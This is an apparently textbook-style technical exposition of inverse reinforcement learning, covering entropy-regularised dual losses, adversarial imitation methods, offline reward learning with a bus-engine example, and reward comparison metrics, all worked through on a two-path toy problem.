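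Causal entropy counts only the randomness in the agent's own choices. An older version of the method uses the entropy of whole trajectories, which includes the environment's randomness. In a random environment, this makes a trajectory's probability proportional to its transition probabilities times exp(return), as though the agent could influence chance outcomes. Gleave and Toyer illustrate this with a short cut that ends in a reward of −100 half the time. In the two-path problem, suppose that leaving C gives a reward of 4 or −100 with equal probability. The returns through C are then 2 and −50, which average −24, whereas going through B always returns 1. The older model gives a weight of e¹ = 2.7 to B and 0.5 × e² = 3.7 to the run through C that returns 2, so it predicts that the demonstrator goes through C 58% of the time. The causal version predicts that she almost never does.

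The standard way to solve a constrained problem is to move the constraint into the objective, with a multiplier θ for each feature. This gives the Lagrangian,

Λ(π, θ) = H(π) + θ · (F(π) − F_E).

For a fixed θ, the part that depends on the policy is θ · F(π) + H(π). This is the policy's value under the reward R̂(s, a) = θ · φ(s, a), plus its entropy. The multipliers are therefore the weights of a reward function, although they entered the problem only to enforce a constraint. Maximising Λ over policies gives the dual function of θ, which the learner then minimises:

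L_soft(R̂) = maximum over π of [Ĵ(π) + H(π)] − Ĵ(π_E).

The entropy-regularised dual loss is the duality gap with an entropy bonus for the competing policy. The demonstrator gets no bonus in the formula, but her entropy doesn't depend on the candidate reward, so adding one wouldn't change which reward has the lowest loss.

Setting the derivative of Λ to zero for every action probability, while keeping the probabilities in each state summing to one, gives the best policy:

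Q(s, a) = R̂(s, a) + γ · (average of V(s′) over next states)

V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a)

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)).

These are the usual equations for optimal values, except that a smooth function, the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, replaces the maximum over actions. Soft value iteration solves them by working backwards from the last step. The first term of the loss is then the average of V(s₀) over starting states.

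In the two-path problem, the only choice is at state A. Under the true reward, Q is 1 for B and 0.5 for C, so V(A) = log(e¹ + e^0.5) = 1.474, and the policy goes through B with probability exp(1 − 1.474) = 0.622. This matches the Boltzmann demonstrator from the first section. The two models differ when there are several choices in a row, because Q here includes the entropy of later choices.

### The same loss as a likelihood

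The policy formula says that log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Substituting the formula for Q and adding up the steps of a trajectory makes the V terms cancel, as potentials do:

−Σₜ γᵗ log π(aₜ | sₜ) = V(s₀) − Ĝ(ξ) + Σₜ γᵗ⁺¹ [V(sₜ₊₁) − (its average given sₜ and aₜ)].

The left side is the negative log-likelihood of the demonstrated actions, with less weight on later ones. On the right, V(s₀) − Ĝ(ξ) averages to L_soft over the demonstrations. The final sum measures how much better the outcomes were than expected, given the actions taken. It averages to zero over unlimited demonstrations, and it is always zero when each action has only one possible outcome. In both cases, minimising the dual is the same as maximising this weighted likelihood.

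With a finite log from a random environment, minimising the dual loss and maximising the likelihood are different problems. If a demonstrator has a few lucky runs, minimising the dual loss treats the states she happened to reach as ones she favours, whereas the likelihood depends only on her actions. The dual loss is easier to minimise, however. It is the maximum over policies of Ĵ(π) + H(π) − Ĵ(π_E), which is linear in the reward for each policy, so the loss is convex and gradient descent can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that the luck term, a difference between values of V, makes the likelihood nonconvex in general.

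The loss is convex in the weights θ only if the reward is linear in them. With a neural-network reward, the loss is no longer convex and the feature-matching derivation no longer holds, though Gleave and Toyer say that the likelihood version still appears to work well in practice.

The gradient of the likelihood is F_E − F(π), the demonstrator's feature totals minus those of the current best policy. The learner raises the reward for whatever the demonstrator does more often than the policy, solves the control problem again, and repeats. This is called dual ascent, although in this notation it is gradient descent.

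Suppose the features in the two-path problem are leaving B and leaving C. The demonstrator's discounted totals are 0.311 and 0.189. With both weights at zero, the policy takes each path half the time, so its totals are both 0.25. A step of size 4 changes the weights to 0.245 and −0.245, so the estimated return gap D̂ is 0.245 and the policy goes through B 56% of the time. D̂ rises to 0.37 and 0.43 over the next two steps and converges to 0.5, the true gap.

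### What the loss determines

The final weights in this example are 0.5 for leaving B and −0.5 for leaving C, while the true rewards are 2 and 1. The two sets differ by potential shaping, with Φ(A) = 0.75 and Φ(B) = Φ(C) = 1.5. Shaping lowers Q(s, a) by Φ(s) for every action in state s, so V(s) falls by the same amount and Q − V stays the same. The policy and the likelihood therefore don't change.

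*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) describes the loss as flat along these directions, and adds a normalisation to pick one reward from each family. A normalisation, such as setting three of the four rewards in the two-path problem to zero, gives no evidence that the chosen reward is the true one. Econometricians had met the same problem earlier. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, Magnac and Thesmar proved in 2002 that shaping is essentially the only ambiguity in dynamic discrete choice models, which economists use to infer people's preferences from sequences of decisions.

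| Reward | D̂ | Loss, B 62% of the time | Loss, always B | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.5 | 0.663 | 0.474 | 0 |
| Shaped candidate | 0.5 | 0.663 | 0.474 | 0 |
| Zero for every move | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | up to 0.5 |
| Reversed candidate | −0.05 | 0.700 | 0.718 | 0.5 |
| True reward, times 20 | 10 | 3.78 | 0.00005 | 0 |

In this problem the loss has the same form as the Bradley-Terry loss, log(1 + exp(D̂)) − qD̂, where q is the fraction of runs through B. For q = 0.622, its minimum is at the true gap, D̂ = 0.5. Without the entropy bonus, the duality gap for the same demonstrator was lowest at D̂ = 0. The regularised loss also determines the scale of the reward, because a larger reward implies fewer mistakes. But as with β in the first section, recovering the scale depends on knowing the weight of the demonstrator's entropy bonus.

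If the demonstrator always chooses B, q = 1 and the loss is log(1 + exp(−D̂)), which keeps falling as D̂ grows. No reward minimises it, so an optimiser pushes the estimated gap towards infinity. A small sample can have the same effect. The 62% demonstrator goes through B five times in a row about 9% of the time, and if a learner sees only those runs, its estimated gap also grows without limit.

Adding a penalty of 0.05D̂² to the loss brings the estimate for the always-B demonstrator back to 1.63, and a penalty of 0.005D̂² gives 3.36. The size of the estimate then reflects the penalty and doesn't measure how much the demonstrator prefers B. The larger penalty also lowers the estimate for the 62% demonstrator from 0.5 to 0.35, however many runs there are.

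The model can also get the sign wrong, because extra actions raise a state's soft value even when they are duplicates. Suppose B had four identical exits. Its soft value would rise by log 4 = 1.39, or 0.69 after discounting. A real driver who ignores the duplicates would still go through B 62% of the time, but the learner would subtract the 0.69 due to the extra exits, estimate D̂ = 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, and recommend C.

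### Guarantees on the policy and on the reward

Low loss limits how differently the soft policy, the one that maximises reward plus entropy, behaves from the demonstrator. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that without discounting, and if some candidate reward explains the demonstrator exactly, the loss exceeds its minimum by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between her trajectories and the soft policy's. This is the average logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities. If the excess is e and true returns span a range of M, a standard inequality gives

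J(π_E) − J(soft policy) ≤ M√(e/2).

For the reversed candidate and the 62% demonstrator, e is 0.037 and M is 0.5, so the bound is 0.068. The soft policy goes through B 49% of the time and earns 0.067 less than the demonstrator, almost exactly the bound.

That guarantee covers only an agent that keeps the entropy bonus. An agent that maximises the reversed candidate without the bonus always goes through C, and does 0.31 worse than the demonstrator and 0.5 worse than the best policy. A small error in the estimated return gap changes a soft policy only slightly, but it can make an agent without the bonus switch routes.

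Renard, Schlaginhaufen and colleagues (2024) prove the two kinds of guarantee separately in *Convergence of a model-free entropy-regularized inverse reinforcement learning algorithm*. Their algorithm alternates single updates to the policy and the reward, without solving the control problem for each new reward. It needs on the order of 1/ε² simulated samples to find a reward under which the demonstrator is within ε of optimal. It needs about 1/ε⁴ to find a reward whose soft policy is within ε of the demonstrator's policy in total variation distance (the largest difference in the probability of any event). Reducing ε from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the first number by 100 and the second by 10,000. The second grows faster because of the square root in the inequality above, which means the excess loss must fall to about ε² to guarantee a policy error of ε.

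These results assume a simulator that can start from any state and action, linear rewards with bounded weights, and policies that keep visiting the states that matter. If no reward in the class explains the demonstrator's behaviour, the shortfall adds to ε. Neither guarantee implies that the learned reward is close to the true one. For example, at a tolerance of 0.05, the flat reward, with an excess of 0.030, and the reversed candidate both pass the first test.

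### Replacing the inner problem with a classifier

Dual ascent solves a complete control problem for every reward update, which is impractical for most robots. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, avoids this by training a classifier and a policy together. The classifier gives each move a score c(s, a) between 0 and 1. *Adversarial Dual On-Policy Distillation from Expressive Teacher* (2026) states the classifier's objective in the same form as ORIL's.

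GAIL compares the demonstrations with the agent's own latest behaviour instead of a fixed log, so the agent has to practise in the environment. The next section covers versions that learn from a fixed log. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey, gives the agent's reward as −log(1 − c). If r is now the ratio of the demonstrator's visits to the agent's, the best score is again c = r/(1 + r), so this reward is log(1 + r).

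When the agent matches the demonstrator, r is 1 everywhere and every move earns a reward of log 2 ≈ 0.69. An agent trained from scratch on this constant final reward in the two-path problem would be indifferent between B and C, so GAIL's guarantee covers only the policy.

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL, 2018) also recovers a reward. It builds the classifier from a function f and the agent's action probabilities, c = exp(f)/(exp(f) + π(a | s)), and trains the agent on log c − log(1 − c), which equals f − log π(a | s). At convergence, f is the logarithm of the demonstrator's action probabilities. In the two-path problem, f is −0.47 for the move to B, −0.97 for the move to C and 0 for both exits, so the return gap is 0.5. This f is the true reward shaped with V as the potential. Gleave and Toyer stress that the key results hold only when every action has a deterministic outcome.

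The choice of reward formula affects training before convergence. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) compares several formulas and searches for better ones with an evolutionary algorithm guided by a language model.

| Reward formula | Demonstrator visits 4 times as often | Equal visits | Agent visits 4 times as often |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL, −log(1 − c) | 1.61 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
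| Common variant, log c | −0.22 | −0.69 | −1.61 |
| AIRL, log c − log(1 − c) | 1.39 | 0 | −1.39 |

GAIL's reward is always positive, so an agent gains by prolonging the episode regardless of how it behaves, while the variant's reward is always negative, so the agent gains by ending it. Gleave and Toyer note that a simulated hopper can look competent when it earns a constant reward until it falls over. A good score on such a task is weak evidence that a method has learned anything, and they recommend tests with episodes of fixed length.

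Adversarial training is also unstable, because the classifier's reward reflects only the difference between the demonstrator and the current agent. If the agent goes through B 90% of the time and the demonstrator 62%, AIRL's formula gives a reward of −0.37 for each move through B and 1.33 for each move through C. An agent that fully maximised this reward would always go through C, and the next classifier's reward would then favour B. Practical methods avoid these swings by making only small changes to the agent between classifier updates, which makes the results sensitive to tuning. As long as the agent never visits the demonstrator's states, a perfect classifier also gives every failure the same score, as it does with a fixed log.

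### Small steps that stay on the dual

Diwan, Tateo and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Region Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, return to dual ascent with a cheaper inner step. Their reward update is

new reward = (1 − ε) · old reward + ε · κ · log(demonstrator's visits / agent's visits),

where κ sets the weight on matching the demonstrator relative to entropy. Unlike GAIL's reward, this one accumulates over the iterations and doesn't vanish when the agent matches the demonstrator. The update improves the dual only if the agent is already soft-optimal for the old reward, which would normally mean solving the control problem every time.

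Their solution is to improve the policy only within a trust region, a limit on how far it may move from the previous policy, and then adjust the reward to suit the policy. Let η be the multiplier on that limit. The best policy within the trust region for a new reward is also the unrestricted soft-optimal policy for

(new reward + η · log of the old policy) / (1 + η).

The logarithm of the old policy is Q − V, which is the old reward after shaping. So, up to shaping, the expression is an average of the new and old rewards. A smaller step, ε/(1 + η), would have produced this reward. The algorithm takes that smaller step instead, so the policy and the reward match again.

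In the two-path problem, suppose the old reward is flat, the old policy splits evenly, and the proposed reward update gives a return gap of 1. The soft-optimal policy for that gap goes through B 73% of the time, but the trust region limits the policy to 60%. A policy that goes through B 60% of the time is soft-optimal for a gap of log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. The algorithm therefore cuts the reward step to 41% of its proposed size, and the policy needs no further training before the next update.

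Diwan and colleagues still train a classifier to estimate the ratio of visits, but in their method a more accurate classifier always helps, whereas in GAIL it can stall learning. They tested the method on simulated walking and running robots, including a four-legged machine and a humanoid that learned from motion capture, with 20 random seeds per task. Its interquartile mean score, which averages the middle half of the results, was 2.4 times that of the earlier imitation methods. Adding the same trust region to GAIL did not reproduce the gain, so the trust region alone can't explain it.

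They also froze the learned reward and trained new agents on it from scratch, in the original environment and in one with changed dynamics. A score near 1 means the agent performs about as well as the expert.

| Task and change | Trust region: training, retraining, transfer | AIRL: training, retraining, transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Point maze, flipped | 1.03, 0.98, 0.96 | 0.45, 0.35, 0.06 |
| Ant, front legs disabled | 0.91, 0.63, 0.89 | 0.59, 0.10, 0.42 |
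| Half-cheetah, headwind | 0.83, 0.70, 0.63 | 0.39, 0.08, 0.16 |
| Half-cheetah, Mars gravity | 0.83, 0.70, 0.30 | 0.39, 0.08, −0.10 |
| Hopper, no change tested | 0.49, 0.36, – | 0.68, 0.12, – |

The two-path problem suggests one reason why AIRL's rewards transfer badly. If someone swapped the turns at A, so that the turn for B led to C, AIRL's f would still favour the old turn, because f attaches the value of B to the turn. The agent would go through C and lose 0.5. A reward on the exits would still be correct after the swap. The standard loss is the same for both rewards, so a learner has to restrict the reward, for example by making it ignore actions.

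The trust-region rewards were better but still had clear weaknesses. Mars gravity more than halved the half-cheetah's score, and AIRL learned the hopper task better during training. The ant scored higher after transfer than after retraining in its original environment, which may reflect noise between seeds or different scales. Diwan and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee of steady improvement doesn't fully carry over to neural networks, that their best-performing variant departs slightly from the theory, and that shaping remains unresolved.

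### When copying the actions is enough

Behavioural cloning fits the action probabilities directly to the demonstrations by maximum likelihood, without learning a reward, and needs neither a simulator nor a model of the environment. In the two-path problem it gives the same policy as the entropy-regularised loss, which goes through B 62% of the time. The usual objection is covariate shift, in which a cloned driver makes a small mistake and reaches a place the demonstrator never visited, where it has no data about what to do. A driver trained by inverse reinforcement learning can plan a way back if the learned reward extends sensibly to such places.

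*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* compares how many demonstrations the two approaches need. Cloning is equivalent to the min-max loss when the candidate rewards are the logarithms of the candidate policies. For other linear rewards with d features, the paper proves that the excess KL divergence and the squared error in the reward weights both shrink as 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. Earlier guarantees shrank as 1/√n, so halving the error took four times as many demonstrations instead of twice as many. In the simplest case, where outcomes are deterministic and some candidate reward explains the demonstrator's behaviour, the error is proportional to d/n, and no method can improve on that rate for the weights by more than logarithmic factors.

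The theorem assumes bounded features, a known environment, enough demonstrations, and a loss that curves in every direction of the weights, so flat directions, such as those from reward shaping, have to be removed first. The data don't have to cover every state. If no reward in the class explains the demonstrator's behaviour, the learned policy still approaches the best one the class can produce.

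The squared error weights each direction by the loss's curvature, so it can be small even when the reward is poorly known. In the two-path problem the curvature is q(1 − q). With 100 runs from the 62% demonstrator, the estimated return gap has a standard error of about 0.2. If the true gap were 5, the demonstrator would go through B 99.3% of the time, and the learner would need about 35 times as many runs to reach the same standard error.

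Cloning achieves the same d/n rate when the logarithm of the policy is linear in d features, up to normalisation. The better method is therefore the one that gives the simpler description of the demonstrator. Suppose a driver's preferences depend on three features of the road, and she passes through 1,000 junctions with two exits each. Inverse reinforcement learning estimates three weights, while cloning without any assumptions about the road has to estimate 1,000 probabilities. Cloning is the better method for a driver who follows a simple habit that no reward in the class explains.

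Without regularisation, the comparison of loss in return also depends on whether the randomness is in the demonstrator's choices or in the environment. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) points out that cloning estimates the demonstrator's choices, which are easy to learn if she always does the same thing in the same state. Adversarial imitation estimates her average reward, which stays noisy in a random environment even if her choices don't vary. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) collect the known rates and add their own in *Provable Benefits of Regularization*. The table shows how the number of demonstrations and practice episodes grows as the target error ε shrinks.

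| Method | Demonstrator | Quantity brought below ε | Demonstrations | Practice episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | Deterministic | Loss in return | 1/ε | 0 |
| Cloning | Any | Loss in return | 1/ε² | 0 |
| Model-based adversarial imitation | Any | Loss in return | 1/ε² | 1/ε² |
| Min-max loss, linear rewards | Any | KL divergence | 1/ε | 0 |
| Adversarial imitation with two penalties | Any | Regularised gap | 1/ε | 1/ε |

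The rows are not directly comparable. In the fourth row, 1/ε demonstrations give a KL divergence of ε, which by the general inequality allows a loss in return of up to about √ε. Guaranteeing a loss in return of ε this way therefore takes about 1/ε² demonstrations. The fourth row needs no practice in the environment because it assumes the environment is known.

The last row is Zhou and colleagues' own method. It penalises the policy for moving away from a reference policy, which amounts to an entropy bonus when the reference chooses uniformly at random. It also penalises the average squared reward over the demonstrator's and the agent's visits. Each penalty adds curvature to the problem, so sampling errors enter the bound squared. The theorem assumes that the class of value functions can express the result of every planning step, and that the value and reward classes both have limited complexity.

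The faster rate holds for the penalised objective with fixed penalties, and Zhou and colleagues say that it doesn't directly imply the same rate for the loss in return. Fixed penalties leave a bias that more data can't remove, like the one that lowered the estimated return gap from 0.5 to 0.35. Shrinking the penalties in proportion to ε would reduce the bias, but the bound contains the inverse of each penalty's weight, so the amount of data required would again scale as 1/ε².

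## Dual functions for learning from a fixed dataset

Most of the methods in the previous section need a simulator, a known environment or practice, because computing the soft value V means working out where each action leads. Many learners have only a log of transitions, each made up of a state, an action and the next state. They can avoid planning by reversing the calculation. Instead of proposing a reward and solving for the action values Q, the learner proposes Q and reads off the reward that would produce it:

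R̂(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ · (average of V(s′) over next states), where V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a).

Every Q defines a reward in this way, so the learner has no control problem to solve. However, the formula's average over next states is hard to estimate. In a large problem, a log rarely contains the same state and action twice, so the learner usually has only one next state from which to estimate the average.

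### Why one next state is not enough

When the reward for an action is known, a learner can check Q with the Bellman error, which is R(s, a) plus the discounted average of V(s′), minus Q(s, a). It is zero when the values are right. Suppose an action earns 0 and leads, without discounting, to a state worth 0 or a state worth 2 with equal probability, and Q predicts 1. The prediction is exactly right, so the Bellman error is 0. But each logged transition misses the prediction by 1 in one direction or the other, so the average squared sample error is 1. In general,

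average squared sample error = (Bellman error)² + γ² · variance of V(s′).

The variance term doesn't shrink with more data, and because it depends on Q, it changes which Q has the lowest loss. Suppose the two next states lead straight to the end with known rewards of 0 and 2, and the learner fits all three values by minimising the squared sample errors. It estimates 0.5 and 1.5 for the next states, because pulling the two values together reduces the variance. These wrong values give a loss of 0.5 per run, while the correct ones give 1.

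This is the double-sampling problem. The learner could solve it with two independent next states from the same state and action, by multiplying one sample's error by the other's. In the example, the product is 1 or −1 equally often, which averages to the correct 0. A simulator can supply the second sample, but a fixed dataset usually doesn't include one. The problem doesn't arise when each state and action has only one possible next state.

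### A second function that removes the variance

The variance of a quantity is the smallest average squared error that any constant guess can achieve. In the example the best guess is 1, which has an average squared error of 1, and subtracting this from the biased loss gives 0. A learner can train a second function, ζ(s, a), to predict V(s′) by ordinary regression, and use it as the guess for every state and action:

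(Bellman error)² = maximum over ζ of the average of [(R(s, a) + γV(s′) − Q(s, a))² − γ²(V(s′) − ζ(s, a))²].

The formula takes a maximum because a poor ζ subtracts too much. For example, a guess of 0 has an average squared error of 2, which would make the squared Bellman error −1.

The function ζ is a dual variable. For any number x, x² is the maximum over h of 2xh − h², and the formula above follows by taking x as the Bellman error and h as R + γζ − Q. One sample is now enough because the V(s′)² terms cancel when the brackets are expanded. What remains is linear in V(s′), so averaging over single samples introduces no bias.

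Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2026), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, build a reward-learning loss on this correction. Their demonstrator is the maximum-entropy agent from the previous section. The likelihood of her actions determines the differences between the Q values in each state, through the logarithm of her odds, but leaves one number per state undetermined. To fix it, they assume that one action in every state, the anchor, has a known reward. The learner then minimises over Q, and maximises over ζ, the average over the log of

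−log π_Q(a | s) + 1[a is the anchor] · {(R(s, a) + γV(s′) − Q(s, a))² − γ²(V(s′) − ζ(s, a))²},

where π_Q(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)), and 1[·] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

The Bellman part applies only to anchor actions, whose rewards are known. With unlimited data, the correct Q minimises both parts at once, and Kang and colleagues prove that any other Q that does so must match it on the states the demonstrator reaches. The learner then recovers the rewards of all other actions in those states as R̂ = Q − γζ, where ζ also supplies the missing average.

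In the two-path problem, B and C have only one exit each, so those exits have to be anchors, with known rewards of 2 and 1. If the learner also knows that moving from A to C earns 0, that move has a Q value of 0.5. The demonstrator moves to B 62% of the time, and the log odds of that choice add 0.5, so the move to B has a Q value of 1. Its reward is therefore 1 − 0.5 × 2 = 0, the only one of the four rewards that comes from the data.

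If the learner sets all the anchors to zero instead, it finds a reward of 0.5 for the move to B. The return gap is still 0.5, so an agent trained on this reward takes the right path. But the reward is attached to the turn, so, like AIRL's, it would mislead the agent if someone swapped the turns at A. Arbitrary anchor values are enough to find some reward that fits the behaviour, as Kang and colleagues note, but predicting behaviour after a change requires the true values.

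### The algorithm and its guarantee

Their algorithm, GLADIUS, alternates between two small updates:

1. Holding Q fixed, adjust ζ to reduce the average of (V(s′) − ζ(s, a))² over a batch of logged transitions.
2. Holding ζ fixed, adjust Q to reduce the full loss on a batch.

The regression for ζ uses all logged actions, because the reward formula needs ζ for each of them. If every action has only one possible outcome, the learner can use V(s′) instead of ζ.

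The loss is not convex in Q, but Kang and colleagues prove that it satisfies the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, under which the squared size of the gradient is at least proportional to the excess loss. The gradient is therefore zero only at a global minimum, so gradient descent can't get stuck elsewhere. A sum of two functions that satisfy the condition doesn't always satisfy it, but this one does because the likelihood controls the differences between actions and the Bellman part controls the overall level in each state. With N transitions and T updates, the root-mean-square error in Q over the demonstrator's visits has one part that shrinks as 1/√N and another that shrinks, at best, as 1/T^(1/4), so halving the second part takes 16 times as many updates.

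The theorem assumes that the class of candidate Q functions contains the true one. It also assumes that the parameters can change Q and ζ independently at every state-action pair where the loss evaluates them, which requires at least as many parameters as pairs. Linear models with enough features and very wide neural networks can satisfy this.

Under the second assumption, ζ is flexible enough to match V(s′) exactly at every pair that occurs only once in the log. The estimated variance at those pairs is then zero, so the correction vanishes and the learner is again minimising the biased loss. In large problems, the correction therefore works only if ζ averages over similar pairs, which the assumption does not ensure. The stated rates also treat the constants as fixed, although the independence condition can only get harder to satisfy as new pairs enter the log.

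### Replacing bus engines

Kang and colleagues tested GLADIUS on a standard economics problem that John Rust introduced in 1987. Each period, a manager decides whether to maintain a bus engine, at a cost equal to its mileage on a scale from 1 to 20, or replace it at a cost of 5 and reset the mileage to 1. Maintained engines gain 1 to 4 units of mileage at random, so the double-sampling problem arises. The table gives the average percentage error in the estimated rewards, weighted by how often the manager faces each choice. Each bus has 100 periods of data.

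| Method | 50 buses | 1,000 buses | 5,000 buses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rust's method, given the transition probabilities | 3.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| Two-stage likelihood, given the transition probabilities | 3.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| GLADIUS | 3.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Inverse soft Q-learning | 114 | 113 | 119 |
| Behavioural cloning | 81 | 72 | 46 |

GLADIUS did slightly better than Rust's method and the two-stage method, which is surprising because those two had the correct linear formula for the rewards. It did better because most of the data, and so most of the weight in the comparison, come from mileages of 1 to 5, where GLADIUS is very accurate. At a mileage of 10, where maintenance costs 10, GLADIUS estimated a cost of 13.7 from 50 buses and 9.4 from 1,000, while the two-stage method estimated 9.6 and 10.1. The linear formula, if correct, would be better for predicting what the manager would do with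 older engines.

The large errors in the last two rows arise because neither method uses the known replacement cost, not because there is too little data. Behavioural cloning determines only the differences in value between actions, and inverse soft Q-learning uses a penalty to set the rest.

Kang and colleagues also added irrelevant variables with about 20 possible values each. With 1,000 buses, GLADIUS's error rose from 1.2% with two such variables to 11.4% with 100. Estimating the transition probabilities would be infeasible in a problem of that size. Their networks had two hidden layers of ten units, with far fewer parameters than distinct states, so the convergence theorem doesn't cover these tests. Irrelevant variables are also easier to handle than 100 variables that matter.

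Dropping the Bellman part leaves behavioural cloning, which is enough if the goal is only to copy the demonstrator. Kang and colleagues conclude that imitation is a strictly easier problem and that cloning should do better at it. Their results on three simple control tasks support this only weakly. Cloning usually did slightly better, but GLADIUS beat it on a lunar-landing task with one or three demonstrations, and the differences were small compared with the variation between episodes.

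### Learning a cautious model of the dynamics first

Zeng, Li and colleagues (2023), in *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models*, estimate the dynamics explicitly. They first fit a model of the transition probabilities to logged transitions, which can come from any policy, and build a penalty U(s, a) that is more negative where the model is less certain. In practice, they train several models and base the penalty on the uncertainty these models predict. They then look for the reward R̂ whose soft-optimal policy makes the demonstrator's actions most likely. This policy maximises R̂ + U plus entropy inside the learned model.

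The second stage runs dual ascent inside the learned model, updating the policy once for each reward update. Zeng and colleagues prove that the algorithm approaches a stationary point, and that with linear rewards every stationary point is a global optimum.

Errors in the transition model matter only where the demonstrator goes, because the algorithm's objective differs from the true likelihood by at most a constant times the average transition error over her visits. The number of transitions needed to get within ε of the best likelihood grows as 1/ε², multiplied by the number of state-action pairs she visits and by the number of states she visits. The dataset must also contain enough examples of each of those pairs.

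This guarantee applies to the likelihood, and the penalty can still distort the learned reward. Suppose a log contains little data on leaving C, so the method attaches a penalty of −2 to that move, which lowers the return through C by 1. To explain a demonstrator who goes through B 62% of the time, R̂ + U must make the return through B 0.5 higher than the return through C. Under R̂ alone, the return through B is then 0.5 lower, so an agent that maximised R̂ without the penalty would go through C. The learned reward is therefore safe to use only with the penalty, or once the log covers C well enough for the penalty to be small.

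Zeng and colleagues showed how much the first-stage data matter by varying the transitions used to fit the model while keeping the expert demonstrations the same. The table gives average returns.

| Task | Half-trained agent | Agent's training history | Half-trained agent and expert | Cloning the demonstrations | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,453 | 3,046 | 3,347 | 2,801 | 3,512 |
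| Half-cheetah | 7,641 | 9,237 | 11,231 | 4,472 | 12,175 |
| Walker | 3,989 | 3,995 | 4,201 | 2,329 | 5,384 |

The mixture that included expert transitions gave the best results on all three tasks. This fits the theory, because that mixture covers the demonstrator's states best. With transitions from the half-trained agent alone, the method did worse than cloning on the hopper. The learned rewards also transferred to other data. Zeng and colleagues used a reward learned with the expert mixture to label the transitions in the training history. Offline reinforcement learning on the labelled transitions performed similarly to learning from that history directly.

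*BiCQL-ML* (2025) combines the same likelihood objective with conservative Q-learning, which lowers the estimated values of actions that the log doesn't support. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, this kind of conservatism is separate from the choice of estimator and could also be added to GLADIUS.

### Letting a penalty choose the reward

Inverse soft Q-learning, the method in *IQ-Learn* (2021), also proposes Q and reads off the reward, but needs neither a dynamics model nor an anchor. Write R_Q for the reward that Q defines. With occupancies that sum to one, the learner maximises

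(demonstrator's average R_Q) − (1 − γ) · (average V over starting states) − λ · (demonstrator's average of R_Q²/4).

The first two terms are −(1 − γ) times the entropy-regularised dual loss, so shaping doesn't change them. The lecture note points out that therefore only the final term, which penalises large rewards, selects one reward from the shaping family.

For the 62% demonstrator and a small λ, the penalty leads to a reward of 0.13 for each move through B and −0.21 for each move through C. The return gap is 0.5, which is correct, but the rewards are very different from the true values of 0, 2, 0 and 1. They are the smallest rewards that explain her choices. A larger λ would also shrink the gap.

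The penalty also brings back the double-sampling problem. If the learner estimates R_Q from one next state, the average of the squared estimate includes γ² times the variance of V(s′), so the penalty favours a Q that gives the possible next states similar values. Zeng and colleagues left inverse soft Q-learning out of their results because its performance was unstable.

### What other agents' trajectories add

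The outcome of an action doesn't depend on which policy chose it, so unlabelled trajectories from any policy can help with the part of the problem that involves dynamics. The two-stage method uses them to fit the dynamics model. Inverse soft Q-learning can use them to help estimate the average of V over starting states, because this term equals the average of V(s) − γV(s′) over the visits of any policy with the same starting states. The expression is linear in V(s′), so one next state per transition is enough.

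Unlabelled transitions from other agents could improve ζ, GLADIUS's estimate of the average next value, although Kang and colleagues use only the demonstrator's own data. Suppose the demonstrator took an action four times, and it leads to a state worth 0 or 2 with equal probability. The estimate of the average next value then has a standard error of 0.5, which with a discount of 0.5 contributes 0.25 to the standard error of the reward. Another 396 transitions from other agents would reduce that contribution to 0.025. They would not improve the estimated differences between the demonstrator's Q values, which depend on how often she chose each action. Even unlimited unlabelled data would therefore not remove the error from having few demonstrations, just as it would not remove the error from having few reward labels.

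Extra trajectories can also lead to states that the demonstrator never reached. Her choices there are unknown, so V at those states depends on how the fitted Q, or the reward model in the two-stage method, extrapolates. Under the entropy model, she takes every action with positive probability in the states she reaches, but a finite log may still lack rare actions. The 50-bus log has only five records of maintenance at a mileage of 6 or more.

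Unlike ζ, a dynamics model works for any reward. ζ predicts the next value for one particular Q, so the learner has to refit it whenever Q changes. To predict how the bus manager would respond to a subsidy for new engines, a company can add the subsidy to the learned rewards, relabel the log and run offline reinforcement learning without estimating the dynamics. But Kang and colleagues acknowledge that if the company switches to engines that wear out at a different rate, it has to model the new dynamics and plan with them.

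## Distances that ignore irrelevant differences between rewards

None of the losses so far compares a candidate with the whole true reward, because the learner doesn't have it. Someone testing a learning method often has the true reward, because she wrote it. Step-by-step errors are a poor way to compare the learned reward with hers, since the reversed candidate scored better on them than the shaped one.

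A better measure is zero whenever two rewards rank all policies the same way. It has to be a pseudometric, which behaves like a distance except that it may be zero between two different rewards. It therefore obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance between two rewards is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third.

### Standardise, rescale, measure

The distances in this section share a three-step recipe:

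1. Replace each reward with a standard form that is the same for all rewards that differ from it only by potential shaping (and, in some versions, S′-redistribution).
2. Rescale the result, which removes positive scaling.
3. Measure how far apart the two results are.

Skalse and colleagues define a whole family of such distances, the STARC metrics (for standardised reward comparison). Their most practical standard form fixes a policy, such as choosing actions uniformly at random, and computes the value V(s) of every state under that policy. It then sets

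c(R)(s, a) = average over next states s′ of [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)] − V(s).

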